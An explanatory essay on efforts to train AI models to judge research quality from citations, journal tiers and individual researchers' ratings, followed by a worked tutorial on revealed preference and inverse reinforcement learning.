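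The main test used 1,000 pairs with wider gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50%. The team showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model picked the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 81.6% without this training. The trained model's lead of eleven pairs in a thousand could easily be luck, and GPT-5.4 was ahead on computer science papers. A big enough model apparently learns most of this skill from general training.

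The trained model also improved on tests that differed from its training data.

| Which of two papers has more... | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| citations (papers kept out of training) | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| citations (papers from 2025, after the training period) | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| citations (biology preprints) | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| praise from peer reviewers at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
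| online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A separate version trained only on computer science still gained 3 to 7 points in mathematics, physics and a mixed group of other fields.

The peer-review pairs were easy to judge because they came from the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, with a typical gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Training on citations made the model better at predicting which papers reviewers rate highly, as we would expect if citations track quality. But it also made the model better at predicting mentions in the news and on social media, which Tong and colleagues themselves say measure attention rather than scientific quality. A model that had learned only which topics were popular could have made both gains.

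Two further tests make it less likely that the model learned only to favour famous authors or popular subjects. In one, both papers in a pair were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and the same three months. In the other, software matched the papers closely by topic. Training still added between 8 and 12 points. However, the model could have learned narrower fashions, such as a preference for currently popular methods, since two papers on the same topic can use different methods.

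### Ideas scored by other models

The team then used a small version of the trained judge as a reward model. Given a published paper, a second language model generated several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

For each of 200 papers, three other language models voted on which idea had more potential impact: the one the 30-billion-parameter idea generator produced before training or the one it produced after. The idea produced after training won for 81.5% of the papers. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not reflect the ideas' real impact.

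The team also trained the same generator with a judge that had never seen the citation data, and that version won 73.0% of the time. An even match would be 50%, so most of the improvement appeared without any citation training. Training the judge on citations raised the win rate by another 8.5 points, as evaluated by three language models.

### Predicting where a paper was published

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to using citations because citations take years to accumulate, depend partly on the fame of the journal and the author's connections, and aren't available when reviewers decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. The team instead used journals' publication decisions, sorting journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". They reduced each article to a short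 pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. Then they fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further on new examples) to predict the tier from the pitch.

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model in each field scored between 55.0%, in public administration, and 85.5%, in psychology.

In management, the team also tested 48 current journal editors and editorial board members, who rated eight pitches each. On average, they placed 36.2% in the right tier. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding the 31 of 120 pitches on which the vote was tied. The best fine-tuned model got 59.2% right, and eleven of the strongest general-purpose models available in March 2026 averaged 31.1%.

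The experts barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.047 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each pitch received 3.2 ratings on average, so the "majority" was usually a majority of about three people.

These numbers probably understate how well the experts and the general-purpose models judge ideas. The experts' agreement was 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses, so they shared a rough sense of which pitches were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. The general-purpose models also had trouble with the lines, and six of the eleven never put a pitch in the bottom tier. When asked which of two pitches was better, one of these models, GPT-5.2, was right 78.7% of the time. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, up from 76.0% before fine-tuning. That advantage is real but much smaller than the 28-point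 gap between 59.2% and 31.1%.

If an editor calls a pitch exceptional but the article appeared in a journal that Gong and colleagues put in the bottom tier, the benchmark counts this as an error by the editor. The editor may have been wrong. But better journals may have turned down a good idea, or the idea may have been excellent and the statistics dreadful, which the journals could see and the editor couldn't. Gong and colleagues say that the tiers are a proxy for how a field evaluates work and don't measure objective merit. The experiment therefore shows that a model can predict where management research gets published better than individual editors can, but not that the model is a better judge of the research.

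Another experiment by Gong and colleagues suggests that the model's standard is closely tied to a particular time. They trained a model on articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles, and it rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional. They attribute this to journals now receiving more submissions and accepting a smaller share of them. More submissions lower an idea's chance of reaching a top journal without making the idea any worse.

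### One researcher's taste

A field's judgment combines many people's choices, and the combined ranking may not match any one person's, as happened with the five editors and their three photographs. Two projects from late 2026 tried to learn the taste of individual researchers.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two PhD researchers and three language models rate the same 2,000 AI-generated research ideas from −2 to 2. The team trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then measured how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two new ideas a given researcher had rated higher.

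| Reward model trained on ratings by | Correct for PhD 1 | Correct for PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's own reward model did best, but the other researcher's came within 2 points in one case and about 5 in the other. The reward models trained on language models' ratings scored much lower, though part of that gap may come from the set-up, since they also received a literature review. When the team used the personal reward models to train idea generators, PhD 1 preferred the resulting ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons and PhD 2 did in 17. If PhD 1 had no preference, a result of at least 19 would still occur about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that the generators had learned the researchers' preferences.

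Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to separate what researchers share from what is personal. In their system a language model scores every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, and these scores are the same for everyone. A researcher's taste is how much weight they give each criterion, along with some rules for special cases:

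$$U = w \cdot x + \text{rules}$$

Here $x$ is the difference between two proposals' scores, and the researcher prefers the first proposal if $U$ is positive. The weights $w$ start at values meant to represent the whole field and are then adjusted using each researcher's own comparisons. The "hindsight" in the title is later evidence, such as citations and follow-up work. It helps to train the field-wide part, but the finished system doesn't receive it.

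Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals for training and 10 for testing. On an accuracy measure that gives more weight to confident answers, the field-wide version scored 0.680 and the personalized version scored 0.693. With only 70 test comparisons, that difference is roughly one comparison.

The researchers did not all have the same taste. Two of them gave opposite answers on 5 of their 10 test pairs. A single ranking can match only one of them on each of those pairs, so even a perfect model of the field could match at most 15 of their 20 answers. The personalized versions predicted both researchers correctly on 3 of the 5 disputed pairs. Across all 10 pairs, the number of correct predictions rose from 4 to 8 for one researcher and fell from 7 to 6 for the other.

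The "field" in this experiment was also a stand-in, a panel of three language models that saw each pair along with the later evidence and voted on which proposal the research community would prefer. The experiment can therefore show how far a researcher departs from the panel's votes, which may not match how far they depart from their colleagues. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked colleagues directly, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. They estimated that experienced researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time after discussing their disagreements, counting only judgments they felt strongly about. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time.

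### Karl Pearson's neglected paper

In 1901 Karl Pearson, one of the founders of statistics, published "On Lines and Planes of Closest Fit to Systems of Points in Space". According to Pacific Standard's *The Sleeping Beauties of Science*, the paper didn't win acclaim until 2002, 66 years after his death. Scientists in almost every field use its technique, now called principal component analysis, to find the few directions in which their data varies most.

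Suppose someone had trained Tong and colleagues' judge in 1950 on papers from 1901, and one pair set Pearson's paper against a well-cited rival on a topic that everyone has since forgotten. The model would get a reward of 1 for picking the rival and 0 for recognizing the merit of Pearson's paper, so training would make it less likely to pick Pearson's paper again. When citations and merit disagree, this training teaches the model to predict citations. A model that judges merit would score just as well on pairs where the two agree, so we can't tell from an accuracy of 83% which of these the model has learned to do.

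Tong and colleagues define impact as total citations over all time, so Pearson's paper could have been the better one all along, with its 1950 count merely incomplete. But their test on papers from 2025 used citation counts from July 2026, when the oldest of those papers was about a year and a half old. A model that picked out a paper like Pearson's would probably have been marked wrong. They list delayed recognition among their limitations.

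Even a citation count with no time limit could fail to reflect a paper's merit. If Pearson had published the same mathematics only in Icelandic, it would be just as good, but the paper's expected citations in any year would be lower than the original's because few statisticians read Icelandic.

One could defend the field's early verdict on Pearson's method as right for its time, because the value of research depends partly on what people can do with it. Doing his calculation by hand for dozens of variables is laborious, and the method became much more useful once there were computers. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) similarly describes physics papers that lay dormant for decades until better experimental techniques revived them. This defence is reasonable if the question is what a working statistician should have read in 1910. But Tong and colleagues set out to teach a taste for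 long-term impact, which is supposed to take later usefulness into account.

Late recognition can also be measured. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) uses a "Sleeping Beauty index", which compares a paper's citations with a straight line $\ell_t$ drawn from its first year to its best year, $t_m$:

$$\text{SB} = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max\{1, c_t\}}$$

A paper whose yearly citations rise by one each year, from none at the start to ten in year ten, sits exactly on the line and scores 0. A paper with no citations before year ten and ten in that year scores $1 + 2 + \dots + 9 = 45$. A paper that nobody ever cites also scores 0, so the index can identify a sleeping beauty only after its citations have risen.

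CNetS, the Indiana University research centre whose members studied such papers, reports that they are more common than people had thought, and that work ahead of its time can go unnoticed even when its authors are already well known, as Pearson was. But most neglected papers are never rediscovered. Filippo Radicchi, one of the researchers, told Nature (2015) that he would expect a paper still uncited after ten years to stay uncited forever. His prediction is also about citations, but it does mean that neglect alone is a poor reason to think a paper is good.

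### Does the verdict track merit?

A field's verdicts can be informative even though, as Pearson shows, a field can overlook good work. Tong and colleagues appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who held that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste, and they argue that researchers are more likely to reuse and extend good work. Gong and colleagues note that individual reviewers are unreliable. Across 48 earlier studies, reviewers' agreement averaged only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance. Yet thousands of these judgments, combined over decades, sort journals into consistent tiers, and a model can learn what separates the tiers. Gong and colleagues conclude that the system as a whole captures information about quality that no single reviewer can put into words.

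Consistent sorting by journals is limited evidence of good judgment. If every referee in a field disliked interview studies, journals would consistently rank those studies at the bottom. Combining many judgments can cancel out mistakes that people make independently, but it can't remove a prejudice they share.

Models without the fine-tuning score near chance. Gong and colleagues also take this as evidence that their fine-tuned models aren't just picking up superficial cues, but it would happen even if phrasing were all that mattered, because models learn which phrases go with which tier from the fine-tuning. A better test was to cut the pitches down to brief statements of the idea. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had probably learned something about the ideas. A much smaller model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that it had relied heavily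 on the wording and detail that were cut.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a field's choices track something beyond themselves. The team had language models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers published up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. A proposal that matched no published paper might have been an opportunity that everyone had missed. But when experts rated proposals and real papers without knowing which were which, they gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals that resembled nothing in the human literature. The experts had presumably learned their taste in the same field, so their agreement with its choices is partly due to shared training. Still, they judged the ideas without seeing citation counts or journal names, and they tended to reject what the field had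 passed over.

Against this stand several reasons why a paper can do well without being good. One is prestige, which Gong and colleagues raise against citations but don't escape themselves. Outside management, they checked their journal tiers against measures of citation impact, so citations helped to decide the right answers. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, build prestige into the definition. They test whether models can predict a paper's "Academic Taste Index", of which 29.5% is citations, 15.3% is the standing of the journal, and 10.1% is the size and international spread of the team. A model that admires an obscure paper by a single author will lose marks on all three counts. (Five of the index's seven parts rely on principal component analysis, so Pearson's paper eventually found a use in measuring taste.)

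Fashion also affects citations. Tong and colleagues print an example in which their judge compares a new method for training language models with a new way of producing training data. It correctly picks the training method, and its reasoning cites the topic's relevance, the paper's "citation momentum" and how quickly each research area is changing. These are sensible grounds for a forecast, but the losing author could fairly complain if a referee gave them in a review, because hardly any of them concern whether the work is good.

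Citations also lead to more citations, because researchers find papers in the reference lists of other papers. An early lead therefore tends to grow, and two equally good papers can end up with very different citation counts because one happened to be cited more in its first year. Tong and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in citations, so they would have kept pairs like this and labelled the luckier paper as better.

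Reviewers' ratings and citations should agree if both are reliable guides to merit, and at the extremes they do, as the peer-review test showed. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a harder group, 2,365 AI papers that reviewers had rejected and that were later published. By December 2025, 211 of them had at least 29 citations. Among the thousand most cited, the correlation between ratings and citations was only 0.492, where 1 would mean that both put the papers in the same order. Rasool and colleagues treat citations as the better guide and train a model to predict them. Someone who trusts reviewers more could conclude that the same 211 papers became popular despite their flaws, and neither the ratings nor the citations can settle which view is right.

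Part of the trouble is that researchers cite papers for reasons besides approval. They may cite a paper because they used its method, want to refute it, see everyone else citing it, or were told to by a reviewer. The count adds all of these together, and Tong and colleagues treat each citation as a vote for the paper in their labels.

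## Inferring a value function from observed choices

Teams that train on citations treat each choice as a label and ignore what the chooser wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what the chooser wanted by looking for goals that would make the choices sensible. Economists worked out the simplest version of this, for a shopper with a budget, decades before computer scientists took it up.

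### Samuelson's shopper

Nineteenth-century economists explained purchases by the pleasure people got from them, which nobody could observe. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* describes how economists of the 1930s and 1940s gave up on pleasure and kept only a ranking of options from better to worse. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern theory of consumers showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept" (utility is how good an option is in a person's own judgment), and he proposed to start from purchases alone. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson then needed only a rule of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a shopper who has revealed a preference for basket A over basket B never reveals one for B over A.

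Suppose the editor buys cheese and olives at a market stall where the prices change every week.

| Week | Cheese, per 100 g | Olives, per 100 g | What she buys | What it costs | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 | €2 | 100 g cheese, 400 g olives | €9 | €6 |
| 2 | €2 | €1 | 400 g cheese, 100 g olives | €9 | €6 |

Each week, she could have bought the basket she turned down for €3 less than the one she chose, and spent the difference on a little more of both foods. So if she always prefers more food to less, she strictly preferred the olive-heavy basket in week 1 and the cheese-heavy basket in week 2. No utility function can represent both preferences, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

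The condition that more is better matters because it rules out a constant utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that such a function fits any purchases, since a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might as well buy one as another.

The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so a shopper could satisfy it and still reveal a circular preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out circles of any length with the strong axiom. The generalised axiom is slightly looser because it allows for ties. It forbids a circle only if, at some step, the shopper turned down a basket that was cheaper than the one she bought.

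Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that an observer could see what the shopper would buy at every possible price (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Real observers have only a finite number of receipts, but in 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that these are enough for a test. Some utility function in which more is better explains all the receipts if and only if they satisfy the generalised axiom.

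One way to run the test is to look for two numbers for each week $t$: the utility $u_t$ of the basket she bought, and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for how much an extra euro was worth to her. For every pair of weeks they must satisfy

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the basket and $p_t$ the prices. The product $p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$ is how much more week $s$'s basket would have cost at week $t$'s prices. In the editor's case that is −3 both ways, so $u_2 \le u_1 - 3\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 3\lambda_2$. Each basket would have to be worth less than the other.

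Suppose instead that she buys mostly cheese when cheese is cheap and mostly olives when olives are cheap. Each week, her basket costs €6 and the other would have cost €9. If €6 was all she had to spend, she could not have afforded the other basket in either week, so many utility functions fit her choices. Here are three, with $x$ for cheese and $y$ for olives in units of 100 grams.

| Utility function | 400 g cheese, 100 g olives | 100 g cheese, 400 g olives |
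|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ | 3 | 3 |
| the smaller of $x + 2y + 2$ and $2x + y$ | 8 | 6 |
| the smaller of $x + 2y$ and $2x + y + 2$ | 6 | 8 |

Under each function, the basket she bought scores at least as high as anything else she could have bought for €6 that week. The last two functions come from a method in the proof of Afriat's theorem. But the first function scores the two baskets equally, the second scores the cheese higher, and the third scores the olives higher. If a friend offered her either basket as a gift, her receipts would not help us predict which one she would take.

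Afriat's theorem complicates premise 2 of the sceptic's argument, that nobody can infer the method's assumptions from the choices. The editor's original purchases refute the assumption that she was maximizing one fixed utility function in which more is better, but they don't show why it failed. Her taste may have changed between the two weeks, she may have misread the price cards, or two people may share the shopping. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that households frequently fail such tests, and that economists have responded by modelling a household as several people who bargain, each with their own preferences. The magazine's archive would need the same treatment if the publisher chose some of the pictures.

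A researcher could also decide that the editor is careless. Afriat later proposed measuring how much of a shopper's money we would have to count as wasted for the purchases to look consistent. For the editor, it is a third, or €3 out of every €9. The researcher can calculate that share from the receipts, but has to judge whether the money was actually wasted.

Passing the test shows only that a shopper buys as if she were maximizing some function. Economists usually call this function her preferences, a step that Amartya Sen and others have criticized.

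### When one choice affects the next

Afriat's shopper makes separate purchases. The editor's choices for the magazine are connected, since a volcano picture that she prints in June won't be there in July. Computer scientists model connected choices as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states, such as which pictures are on the desk and what month it is;
- a set of actions, such as which picture to print;
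- the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $r$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The value of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$, in the narrow sense of expected future reward, is

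$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and then carrying on.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The program is given everything about the process except the reward, along with behaviour assumed to be optimal, and has to find a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Ng and Russell intended the method both for modelling how people and animals learn and for giving a machine a reward function that would let it behave well in the same domain.

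A machine can copy behaviour without assuming that the behaviour is any good, but copying becomes unreliable when circumstances change. Denmark's tax on new cars has been high for so long, and has varied so little, that economists couldn't tell directly from sales records what Danes would buy under a lower tax. A team of economists instead estimated what Danish drivers want from their cars and used those estimates to predict their choices under other taxes. Rawat and Rust recount that the team found a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off while raising revenue and cutting carbon emissions.

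If the reward depends only on the state, a policy is optimal when its action in every state leads somewhere at least as good, on average, as any other action would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition from the definition of an optimal policy:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

Any reward function that satisfies these inequalities is a solution. Unfortunately, setting every reward to zero always satisfies them, because every state then has value zero and the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$. This is the constant utility function again, and every policy is optimal under it.

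A better algorithm can't solve this problem when the agent is a perfect maximizer. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent with no preferences may do anything, so it may act exactly like an agent with goals. An algorithm that always recognized the agent with no preferences would then be wrong about the agent with goals. The paper therefore requires an algorithm to be right only about agents that have preferences.

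Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer but adds an assumption. Rawat and Rust report a later finding that the rule amounts to assuming, before seeing any behaviour, that few things carry much reward. The rule also treats the person's behaviour as clearly better than every alternative, but real people are sometimes tired or distracted, and they care about things that the program cannot represent.

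### Choosers who usually pick the better option

Most current methods allow for this with a noisily rational model, in which people are likelier to choose an action the more it is worth to them:

$$P(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the chooser is. If the editor has one slot left and two pictures worth 9 and 7 to her, she prints the better one 55% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1, 88% when it is 1, and more than 99% when it is 3. At zero she chooses at random. (With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with values in place of hidden scores.)

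Economists and computer scientists arrived at the formula by different routes. Economists assumed that the chooser always takes the option that is best for her, but that the observer can't see all of her reasons. Each option's value to her therefore has a visible part and a hidden part. If the hidden parts follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, her choices match the formula. Computer scientists started from the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming the most random pattern of behaviour that still agrees with the averages in the data. This is equivalent to giving the chooser a small extra reward for being unpredictable, although Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about unpredictability for its own sake.

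Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two versions are the same model described in different terms, so no one can tell them apart from a record of choices. In a third interpretation, adopted in early work on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the randomness consists of mistakes.

The interpretation affects how to act on the result. Suppose the editor printed the mayor's portrait although the program inferred that she prefers the heron. A program working on her behalf should also have printed the mayor if she had a private reason for her choice, but the heron if she made a mistake.

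### Twenty walks to work

Suppose the editor walks to work across a small grid of streets, going only north or east.

| | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | bakery | canal | office |
| **Middle** | school | park | bank |
| **South** | home | church | station |

Four of the six possible routes go through the park, and she takes one of those four on eighteen of twenty mornings. How much does she like the park?

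Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model an expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features. The simplest case has one feature, so let walking through the park be worth $w$ and everything else nothing. Set $\beta$ to 1 and ignore discounting, since the walk is short. In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a route is proportional to $e$ raised to its total reward. Each park route then gets a weight of $e^w$ and each of the other two gets 1, so

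$$P(\text{park}) = \frac{4e^w}{4e^w + 2}$$

The program starts with $w = 0$, which predicts that she goes to the park on 67% of mornings. She went on 90%, so the program raises $w$. At $w = 1$ the prediction is 84%, and at $w = 1.5$ it is 90%. The exact value is $\ln 4.5$, or about 1.50.

The principle of maximum entropy gives the same answer directly. If the park routes must get 90% of the probability in total, the most even way to divide it is to give each park route 22.5% and each of the others 5%, a ratio of 4.5.

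Larger programs do the same with many features at once. They raise the weight of each feature the person encountered more often than predicted and lower the rest until the predicted averages match the observed ones. Rawat and Rust describe an early application that correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in a held-out sample.

The noisy model also rules out the zero-reward solution. Under this model, if the editor didn't care about the park, she would have less than a one in fifty chance of going through it eighteen or more times. But this depends on assuming that an indifferent walker would be equally likely to take each of the six routes.

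She might behave differently. Imagine that when two directions are equally good she tosses a coin at each corner. Then an indifferent walker would go through the park on half of all mornings, not two-thirds. The early Bayesian method worked like this, with the noise entering separately at each step. Under that model

$$P(\text{park}) = \frac{e^w}{e^w + 1}$$

and the same eighteen walks make the park worth $\ln 9$, or about 2.20, which is nearly half as much again. Once each program has fitted its own $w$, both predict 22.5% for every park route and 5% for the other two. No number of further walks on these streets could show which program is right about how much she likes the park.

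### What stays ambiguous when the rule is known

Suppose the program knows exactly how the editor's wants lead to her actions, and has watched her long enough to know her policy perfectly. It still can't work out her rewards, even if she is perfectly rational. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this observation to a 1998 paper by Russell.

The simplest ambiguity is the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, the best route stays the same. In the noisy model, only the product of $\beta$ and the reward affects behaviour, so doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

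Adding the same amount to the reward for every step also makes no difference here, because all six routes take four steps. If the editor could take longer routes, a bonus for every step would give her a reason to do so. In the standard model, where the process never ends, adding a constant to every reward never makes a difference.

A less obvious ambiguity, potential-based shaping, comes from work that Ng and two colleagues published in 1999. Give each state $s$ any number $h(s)$ and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

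$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

On the editor's walk, let $h$ be 5 for the school and 0 everywhere else. She now gains 5 by going to the school and loses 5 by leaving it. Since she always leaves, the two cancel, and every route has the same total as before. A program could conclude that she likes arriving at the school and dislikes leaving it, and it would predict her walks exactly as well as it would without $h$.

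*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that would produce a given policy in the noisy model. Leaving out its time subscripts, the formula is

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a|s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')] + v(s)$$

where $v$ can be any assignment of numbers to the states, except that it must be zero at the end of the process. Pick whatever numbers you like for how well off the editor is in each place, and there is a reward function that makes those numbers correct and still produces her exact behaviour.

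If every $v$ is zero, her reward for an action is the logarithm of how often she does it. At the school she turns towards the park nine times out of ten, so that turn has a reward of $\ln 0.9$, or −0.11, while turning towards the bakery has a reward of $\ln 0.1$, or −2.30. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits any behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it, because the rewards only restate how often she does each action.

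This happens because there are more rewards to find than independent numbers in the policy. Ten states with three actions each have thirty rewards, but the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy contains only twenty independent numbers. The ten missing numbers are the values of $h$, one for each state. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the program already has all twenty numbers exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) deals with the problem as most methods do, by adding a rule that picks one reward function out of the family.

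Finally, the editor's walks may not show how much she values places she never goes. If she were perfectly rational and went through the park every day, her walks would put an upper limit on the bakery's value to her but no lower limit. The bakery could be slightly less pleasant than the park, or it could terrify her. If her choices were noisy, she would eventually try every route open to her, so we could infer the bakery's value from her walks, but not the value of a beach that these streets don't reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for noisy choosers in a fixed environment with known $\beta$, a change to the rewards leaves behaviour the same exactly when it is a shaping change, a change in places where the chooser never goes, or a combination of the two.

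### Watching the same person somewhere else

These ambiguities matter because the candidate reward functions predict the same behaviour only while the environment stays the same. Suppose the city builds a diversion, so that the street going north from the editor's home bypasses the school and leads straight into the park. One program has inferred that the park is worth 1.5 and nothing else matters. Another has inferred the same, plus 5 for setting off north and minus 5 for leaving the school. The two programs agreed about every walk before the diversion. Now the first predicts that she will set off north on 47% of mornings, while the second predicts 99%, because she gains 5 for setting off north and no longer loses 5 for leaving the school.

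Watching her for a week would show that the second program was wrong. Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this, which Rawat and Rust summarize. An observer who sees the same agent in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences can determine the agent's rewards, except for a constant.

| What could be different | Example from the walks | Would more environments settle it? |
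|---|---|---|
| The scale | Every reward is twice as large | No, unless the program knows $\beta$ |
| A constant | Every step earns 10 extra | Only if the new routes differ in length |
| Shaping | Going to the school earns 5 and leaving it costs 5 | Yes, if the streets lead to different places |
| Places she never goes | The beach is lovely, or dreadful | Yes, if she gets the chance to go there |

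The choice of environments matters as well as the number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A learner taught in the first grid recovers a reward function that works in both, but one taught only in the second is left with an ambiguity that can make it fail in the first.

It's often impossible to put the same person in a second environment, so economists tend to assume an anchor instead. They take the reward for one action in every state as known, usually zero, and measure the other rewards against it. In the example with ten states, this supplies exactly the ten missing numbers, but the assumption can't be checked against the choices. Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong, along with some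 of its predictions about new situations.

However, some predictions are not at risk. Suppose the city planted flowers in the park, making it worth exactly 1 more to her. If both programs were given that number, they would predict the same new walks, because the streets would still lead to the same places.

### Maps, serial novels and named values

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. A team at Google used 110 million trips to infer what travellers want, with a 360-million-parameter model that weighs traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved the company's measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Shaping does little harm here, because Google recommends routes on much the same roads that the model learned from. Shaping would matter more if a planner used the model to predict what travellers would do after a new bridge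 opened.

Rawat and Rust also describe a project that relied on an anchor, a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serial novels online and decide after each episode whether to pay for the next. The team assumed that quitting is worth zero wherever a reader stops, and found that a platform could earn more by giving away weaker episodes and charging for the gripping ones. The anchor is plausible but not obviously right. If stopping at a cliffhanger is unpleasant, a model that scores it at zero will count the unpleasantness as enjoyment of the next episode.

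Neither model explains its rewards in terms that an ethicist would recognize, such as fairness or safety. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tries to supply the missing link by combining both kinds of evidence, comparisons and demonstrations. It gives each named value its own reward function and models a person's overall reward as a weighted sum:

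$$r(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a)$$

The program has to learn what each value means in practice (how far each action serves it) and how much weight the value carries, which can differ from person to person. Its developers tried the method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

The program starts with a list of named values that somebody has already drawn up, so it doesn't discover which values are at stake. The values are also correlated on the road network, which makes their weights harder to learn. If the safe roads in a city also tend to be the quick ones, a driver who takes them may want either safety or speed. To find out which, a researcher would need roads that are safe but slow, or quick but unsafe, just as the diversion was needed to find out about the school.

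### What the program assumes before the first walk

The program has four assumptions built in before it processes any choices. The editor's walks are simple enough to show what each assumption contributes.

The method assumes that all the choices come from one person whose values don't change. Suppose she avoided the park on two of the first six mornings and on none of the other fourteen. Four park walks out of six is exactly what the maximum-entropy model predicts for someone who doesn't care about the park. The program pools all twenty walks, so its answer of 1.50 is too high for the first six mornings and too low for the other fourteen.

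The program's estimate also depends on having a correct list of her options. If roadworks had closed the street between the church and the station, she would have had only one way round the park, and the same eighteen walks would give the park an estimated value of 0.81 instead of 1.50. The magazine's archive is unusually complete because it lists all forty pictures that were on the desk. Most records of choice omit the rejected options; a shop receipt, for example, leaves out what the shopper picked up and put back.

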